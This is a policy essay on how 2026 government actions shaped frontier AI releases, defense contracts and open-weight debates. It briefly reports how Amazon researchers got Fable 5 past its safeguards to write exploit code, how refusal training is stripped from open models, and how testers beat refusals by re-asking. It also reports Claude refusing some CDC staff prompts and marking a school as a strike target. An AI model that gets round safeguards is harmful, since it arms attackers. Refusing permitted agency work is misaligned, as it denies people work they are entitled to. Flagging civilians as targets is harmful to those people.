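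Altman may have changed course because he saw the attention Mythos received and decided that exclusivity sells, or he may have concluded from OpenAI's own model that the danger was real. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, favor a commercial explanation for announcements of this kind in general, grouping warnings about dangerous models with the "fear, uncertainty and doubt" that companies spread while they raise huge sums from investors. However, they cite no document that shows this intention, and elsewhere in the paper they treat the models' hacking abilities as real and growing.

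At first the companies chose who got access to their frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, notes that those chosen often included major enterprise customers. There was a legitimate reason to include them, since a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who uses it. But each company was also deciding which of its customers would get a security advantage over their competitors, and nobody outside the company could appeal.

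The excluded firms had to make do with weaker tools. A British and American government assessment published in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, gives some idea of the gap. It compared the leading closed models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, on 41 real flaws in a piece of browser software, the strongest closed models took full control about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what a trusted partner might get and exaggerates what the public can buy.

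That gap matters most to firms that sell security services, because a small security company without Mythos may have to compete for clients with a large one that has it. Other excluded firms lose less. If Microsoft uses the model to fix its own products, every business that runs them is safer, including Microsoft's rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, which a company can fix without a frontier model.

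### The order of June 12

On June 9, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. It also released Fable 5, the same model with much heavier safeguards, to the public.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon and other companies warned the government. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

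At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

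Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Later it reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an earlier Kimi model, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, models already on general sale posed the same danger that Amazon found. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back, and the government did not publish its evidence.

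Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told industry in three advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the power it now claimed. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

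The immediate cause of the order was the report from Amazon, but Anthropic's warnings probably made the order easier to justify. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that declares its model too dangerous for general release "has already conceded the central premise behind state control." Anthropic had also told the government that it should be able to block unsafe models. It repeated this on the day of the order and objected only that the process was not transparent, fair, or set out in law, which is a reasonable complaint.

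By all public accounts the dispute was about hacking and not biological weapons, but worries about China also played a part. The regulation was aimed at foreign intelligence services, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes concern in Washington that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Weapons framing and race framing therefore both contributed to the order, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

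Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, listed in an annex to his letter. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The State of AI reports that he kept the right to change the list or bring back the license requirement at any time. Fable 5 stayed off. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

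Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also trained a new filter that, by Anthropic's own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered to have its technical staff work alongside the government's testers and to provide a "significant" share of its computing power for the testers' research.

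### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when, in late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit the release. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On that account, OpenAI would have faced the same request even if it had never warned about AI's risks.

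OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter on Mythos, but only for about 20 companies. It had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The approval process was informal, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving "feedback" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the approved customers or even what kinds of organizations they were. Without their names, it is impossible to check whether the government favored anyone.

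OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a source saying that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had good reason to take this seriously, because the order against Anthropic had come two weeks earlier.

Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, according to CNA, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI had itself been picking customers for GPT-5.5-Cyber since May. A company that picks its own customers can suit its business, but it loses that freedom when officials choose. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, an objection that firms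 excluded from Glasswing could also have made.

GPT-5.6 went on general sale on July 9, after 13 days. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were. He expected the next release to go more smoothly, saying "We understand it and know how to go with it better" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). When the government publishes no criteria, a company learns what officials want by going through the process, and a new developer would start without that knowledge.

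The government kept its role after that. In July, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could have early access to future frontier models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. By the autumn, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on advanced AI, was saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* Cato, a libertarian think tank, complains that there is no published threshold for what counts as failing to cooperate.

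### A punishment or a privilege?

The events of June 2026 seem at first to refute the capture theory. Anthropic had given the government early access to its models, advised it on its executive order and let officials take part in its safety tests. Officials then ordered the company's best product off the market in a letter that did not explain why. If Anthropic's warnings had earned it protection, it would have expected better treatment.

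The harm was potentially serious, too. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had just filed for a stock-market listing. Bove points out that the government's apparent power to turn off Anthropic's models could interfere with the listing. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

The comparison with OpenAI also suggests that warnings did not win favorable treatment. Anthropic had made danger a larger part of its public identity, yet it received a compulsory order against products already on sale, while OpenAI received a request about a product it had not launched. But Amodei had refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, while OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and had the advantage of seeing what happened to Anthropic first. OpenAI's gentler treatment may have been a reward for compliance,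 in which case it would be little evidence about the effect of warnings.

The settlement gives the critics more evidence. Anthropic gained a list of over 100 approved American customers for Mythos, a promise of closer work with the government, and a part in setting industry standards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding. If officials adopt this scale, a group of very large companies will have helped define when a jailbreak is serious enough for governments to act.

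There are good reasons to let them do it. They have the models and the experience, and a shared scale might have prevented the confusion of June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Amazon's finding was serious. Anthropic has invited other developers to join. It has also asked for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers, which would reduce the value of private influence. But the present arrangement could become permanent before any such law exists, because it already gives the established companies what they need to sell their models.

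Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune this was "a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic of it, argued that the country had had informal licensing since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Such a system makes personal access to officials more valuable. Altman could discuss his release with two cabinet secretaries, and Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department every day. The customer with employees in Canada, who had no part in those talks, went to court. A startup with a frontier model would probably be closer to the customer's position, though no startup has yet been in this situation.

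That is also the weak point in the critics' case, since it is hard to name a rival that lost. Lutnick's annex limited which customers could use Mythos 5 but did not stop any other developer from selling a model. The restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 cost their developers sales. While Fable 5 was off the market, its users could turn to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese open-weight model, so the immediate beneficiaries of the order were Anthropic's competitors.

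Foreign customers were the clearest losers. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise these countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The Cairo Review likewise expects each new intervention to make Chinese open models more attractive. If customers follow that advice, the American companies will lose some of their market abroad because of their closeness to Washington.

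The agencies wanted the models for their own work. In early June there were reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency with that task would want the most capable hacking model available, whatever its maker had said about the dangers.

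## Defense contracts

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service. Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later. By July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

| Date | Company | Step | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its blanket ban on military use | None |
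| November 2024 | Meta | Opens Llama, its open-weight model, to American defense agencies and their contractors | None (the model is free) |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Offers Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon | Not published |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joins the weapons maker Anduril to work on defenses against drones | Not published |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Announces Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies | Not published |
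| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Sign agreements to build prototypes for the Pentagon | Up to $200 million each |
| December 2025 | Google | Supplies the first model for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform; OpenAI and xAI follow | Not published |
| From February 2026 | OpenAI, Google, xAI | Extend their agreements to classified networks | Not published |

The list is certainly incomplete, because the Pentagon buys much of its AI through Other Transaction Agreements, which do not appear in the government's public spending database. Any ranking of the companies by defense income is therefore partly a guess. The newsletter writer Poulson gives the missing database entry as one reason why a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command attracted little notice.

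### What the agreements were worth

The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may spend less. Over the two years of Anthropic's agreement, it averages at most $100 million a year. Press reports put the company's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $4 billion when it received the award, so the agreement could have added at most 2.5%. By the end of July 2026, reports put annualized revenue above $65 billion, of which $100 million is about 0.15%. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, or roughly 400 times the ceiling.

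This money was a small return for the effort involved, so it is a weak explanation for Anthropic's warnings about weapons. Critics have a better case if they point to the security approvals that came with the agreements. A company needs security clearance before it can support classified projects, and Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 it also obtained the highest security certifications for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. A bank or a hospital might well take such approvals as a sign that Claude is safe to buy, though nobody seems to have measured how much business the approvals brought in.

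The agreements also offered the companies information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under the July 2025 agreements, all four companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, data for testing models on military tasks, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans and help inform the department's AI strategy. The department's AI office expected the awards to help the companies understand its needs, according to Defense Daily's *DoD AI Office Awards Frontier AI Contracts For Workflow Needs*. A supplier that helps its customer decide what to buy has an advantage over firms outside the program, and it can use what it learns in the next competition.

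### Whether warnings won the work

Officials gave other reasons for the awards. Doug Matty, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, said AI would help the department support its troops and "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries", Dawn reported. The White House had already told agencies in April 2025 to use more AI. The stated purpose in the contract papers is to improve military advantage and decision-making. These reasons reflect either the framing of AI as a race with rivals or ordinary interest in a useful technology, and they would explain the awards even if no company had warned about pathogens.

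The Pentagon also treated the companies alike. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that the Pentagon announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day that xAI announced its own. Anthropic and xAI got the same $200 million ceiling, although Anthropic had made the danger of biological weapons a large part of its message to Washington and xAI had said far less about it.

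The heads of all four companies had warned about AI in some form. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had called for a pause in development. The equal awards suggest that warning more loudly did not earn a company more money, but a reputation for taking danger seriously may still have helped all four. Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, ridiculed fears of extinction, received no award that July. There may have been other reasons for this, since the military could already use Llama for free and Llama had by then fallen behind the best closed models. Meta has found other defense work, including a partnership with Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

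The best evidence that warnings helped is in the contracts. The Intercept found that each company was due to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers its own future models might create. The contracts credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft." So the Pentagon paid for warnings, in a small way, and a company that had spent years talking about danger presumably looked like a good source of them. However, xAI's contract contains the same clause, and forecasting was one of many tasks, ranging from logistics to intelligence analysis.

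Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts so far had contained little evidence. She thought they emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products, and preferred that independent assessors do it. Her objection is sensible whether or not the forecasts helped anyone win a contract.

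### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon began discussing with Anthropic how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told the company to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to give up most of them. Its terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it insisted on keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

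Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military cannot do without it.

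Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

Anthropic's rivals gained immediately. On February 27, OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified networks that Altman called "definitely rushed", and Google and xAI soon made their own agreements. An amended OpenAI contract dated February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. These outcomes are close to the opposite of what we would expect if warning about danger helped companies win defense contracts, since the company best known for such warnings lost its place to competitors.

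OpenAI says it has kept similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 principles, under which its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions." If that is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Perhaps OpenAI's wording leaves the military more room, or perhaps officials minded Anthropic's public criticism more than the limits. Outsiders can't settle this by reading the contract, because the government blacked out the entire section on oversight. A second article in The Intercept (2026) reports that one version of the contract included a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this version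 was a draft and that they never agreed to the clause.

Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul, which relays reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. The company made this estimate while it was suing the government. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling of the agreement it had won, and its willingness to bear such a loss is some evidence of sincerity.

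The military did not immediately stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were planning to finish moving classified work to other companies' models within weeks. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

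That may not cover everything. In a television interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos as a separate matter that the whole government was handling. Anthropic also still has contact with the White House. On December 3 officials there met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other signatories of a voluntary accord on AI safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

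### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures in March 2026, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind, and it was relying instead on a loss of "trust." Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and had told it "we are very close here."

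Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A general who depends on Claude during an operation does have reason to worry about this. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

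The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

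The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the law in the California case applies only to a supplier with a hostile motive, and Lin found no such motive. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute this, but the majority read the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only a reasonable judgment that the product is a security risk. On that reading, an honest supplier can be a supply-chain risk if its product might fail when soldiers need it. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

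The majority required little evidence of a risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Every company that trains its own model has the power the court described, so the reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google if either had a dispute with the Pentagon.

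On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that companies would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three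 major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic's victory in California protects it from the broader ban but does not let it back into the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Safety language and military standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a more fundamental accusation than the one about forecasts, that AI companies have replaced the military's strict idea of safety with a looser one of their own. On this account, the companies gain because talk of safety lets them sell products that ordinary safety engineering would reject.

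Safety engineers usually begin by asking how much harm society will accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers turn such a limit into a target for the equipment. On one common scale, the least demanding level allows a safety system to fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and the most demanding allows at most 0.01%. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its target in a particular use.

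Khlaaf and Myers West show that AI companies use established safety and security terms to mean different things. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, but a safety case normally shows that a system has met one. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to test an organization's defenses, but AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers. Companies also claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no number that an engineer could check. An official who recognizes these terms may assume that the product has passed the tests they normally refer to.

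Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate models of this kind for military use. It examined the models' general capabilities instead of their safety in specific uses, and it ended with the creation of a new office for rapid experiments. This shows that the Pentagon adopted the looser approach, but not that companies' language was the reason. The Pentagon had its own reasons to hurry, and in January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism." Khlaaf and Myers West also mainly criticize talk of an arms race and of existential risk, so their argument applies only indirectly to warnings about biological weapons.

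They have a stronger case about reliability. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in November 2026 the evaluation firm Vals AI asked commercial models to mark military targets in images. One set of satellite photographs showed a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, where a strike in February had killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolchildren. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable." The military's own systems, which the researchers did not test, may perform differently, but a buyer relying on a company's general assurances about safety would not have expected these results.

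The strongest evidence against Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, told the military that its own product was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and lost its contracts as a result. In this case, at least, a company used the language of safety to argue for a stricter standard while the Pentagon pressed for looser terms.

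Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a private company was still deciding how much risk was acceptable, a decision they want elected representatives and regulators to make. Anthropic's limits were also only contract terms, and the company could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. These are fair criticisms of how the limits worked, but they do not support the broader claim that companies' safety language serves to lower military standards.

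In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue instead for faster adoption. Writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they say American defense planning is too slow for the technology. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, and they fear that AI will let an adversary find a weakness much sooner. They want closer partnerships between AI companies and security agencies, partly because China already has them. If they are right, spending years agreeing on what risk is acceptable would also be dangerous. But the need for speed is a reason to test models quickly, not to accept a vaguer test. Generous and colleagues also rely partly on the companies' own safety policies as evidence of how dangerous AI could become, the kind of dependence that worries Khlaaf.

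### What the dispute says about biological risk

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over autonomous weapons and surveillance, so their dispute provides very little evidence about whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon or whether Anthropic has exaggerated that danger. AI companies also handle military uses and biological weapons differently. The Vals AI researchers never encountered an automated filter that blocked a request to pick military targets, although the same companies run such filters on requests about biological weapons.

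In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Filters meant to stop people from making biological weapons are a likely cause, given what the agency studies, though Lin's ruling does not describe the prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted refusals at one agency as evidence that Claude might fail the military during an operation. If the filters were the cause, a precaution against the danger Anthropic had warned about helped the Pentagon justify excluding the company.

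## The case against open-weight models

Anthropic can put a filter between Claude and its users because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. After that, the developer may never know who is running the model or what they ask it. This loss of control is the main security argument against open weights, and a company that sells access to a closed model has an obvious interest in governments accepting that argument.

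### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026. If it had published the weights, copies would have been on computers all over the world, and neither the company nor the government could have recalled them.

The developer of an open model also cannot watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard in copies that people have already downloaded, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and downloaded copies keep that training, but users can often remove it with further training. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost of doing this to a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. DeepSeek V4-Pro,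 another Chinese model, refused some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

This argument applies only to models that can do something dangerous, so it depends on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 further behind, at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open model the Chinese company Zhipu released in June performed as well overall as an American model from six months earlier, and as well at hacking as one from four months earlier. On AISI's hacking tests, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

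AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers get something as good without safeguards. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to have given defenders about five months. In September, according to the House report, an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits at a comparable level. A lot of software can be fixed in five months, but a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute, so a biological threat would leave defenders worse off. However, AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so its results do not show that open models can help anyone make a biological weapon.

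### Free models and the price of closed ones

Customers who can make do with the capabilities of four months ago can save a lot of money. AISI compared the cost of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could always solve, using the developers' advertised prices. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

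Open models also put pressure on prices because any cloud provider can download the weights and offer the model for little more than the cost of running it, while a closed developer has to recover what it spent on training. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open model Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its own models on a version of Kimi. In October 2026 the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, so the ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

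Closed developers therefore have a clear commercial reason to want limits on open models, especially Chinese ones. That motive alone does not show what they have asked for or what they have obtained.

### From marginal risk to OpenAI's own release

The early debate was about how much an open model adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the marginal risk. They proposed starting with a particular threat, such as a terrorist who wants to make anthrax, and then assessing how great the danger is without open models, what defenses exist, how much an open model adds, and how easily defenders could adapt. If a terrorist could find the same instructions in a library, the model has added little. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse, including those on biological weapons, had not made this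 comparison.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, took a similar view in July 2024. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked the agency for advice on open weights, including the danger of biological weapons. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Amodei had warned the Senate about the weapons risk a year earlier. Officials therefore knew about the warning, studied it and decided against the rule that would have helped closed developers most.

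OpenAI proposed a narrower restriction in March 2025, in the same White House submission that sought relief from state AI laws. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed banning certain Chinese-produced models in countries friendly to the United States. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI meant a condition on data centers in countries that wanted American chips, and did not want to stop people from using DeepSeek. The main reasons OpenAI gave were privacy, security and the theft of intellectual property. OpenAI was asking the government to limit a competitor's product, but it cited concerns about China much more than concerns about pathogens.

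Five months later OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model further, as an attacker might, to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. They let it browse the web for the biology tasks. They compared it with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger. The altered model did worse than o3. It did slightly better than existing open models at some biological tasks, but not by enough to change the level of capability that was generally available.

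The release suggests that OpenAI did not consider all open weights too dangerous, and the method directly addressed the problem of removable safeguards. But OpenAI reasoned partly that other developers had already published models nearly as capable. This marginal-risk test has a weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time, because each new open model can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger becomes large.

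### July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by July 27. Four days after the launch, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering how to discourage American firms from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases, and warnings about cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organizations. Listing them might have achieved less than officials hoped, since Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 and was still publishing models that Americans could download.

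Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI warned about distillation in particular. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, without explaining how the framework would treat open models. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but there were no detailed American standards at that point.

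On July 24 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions, signed by 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open models increase competition and give customers control over their own data. It concedes that nobody can control weights after publication, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. It adds that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail" without outsiders noticing.

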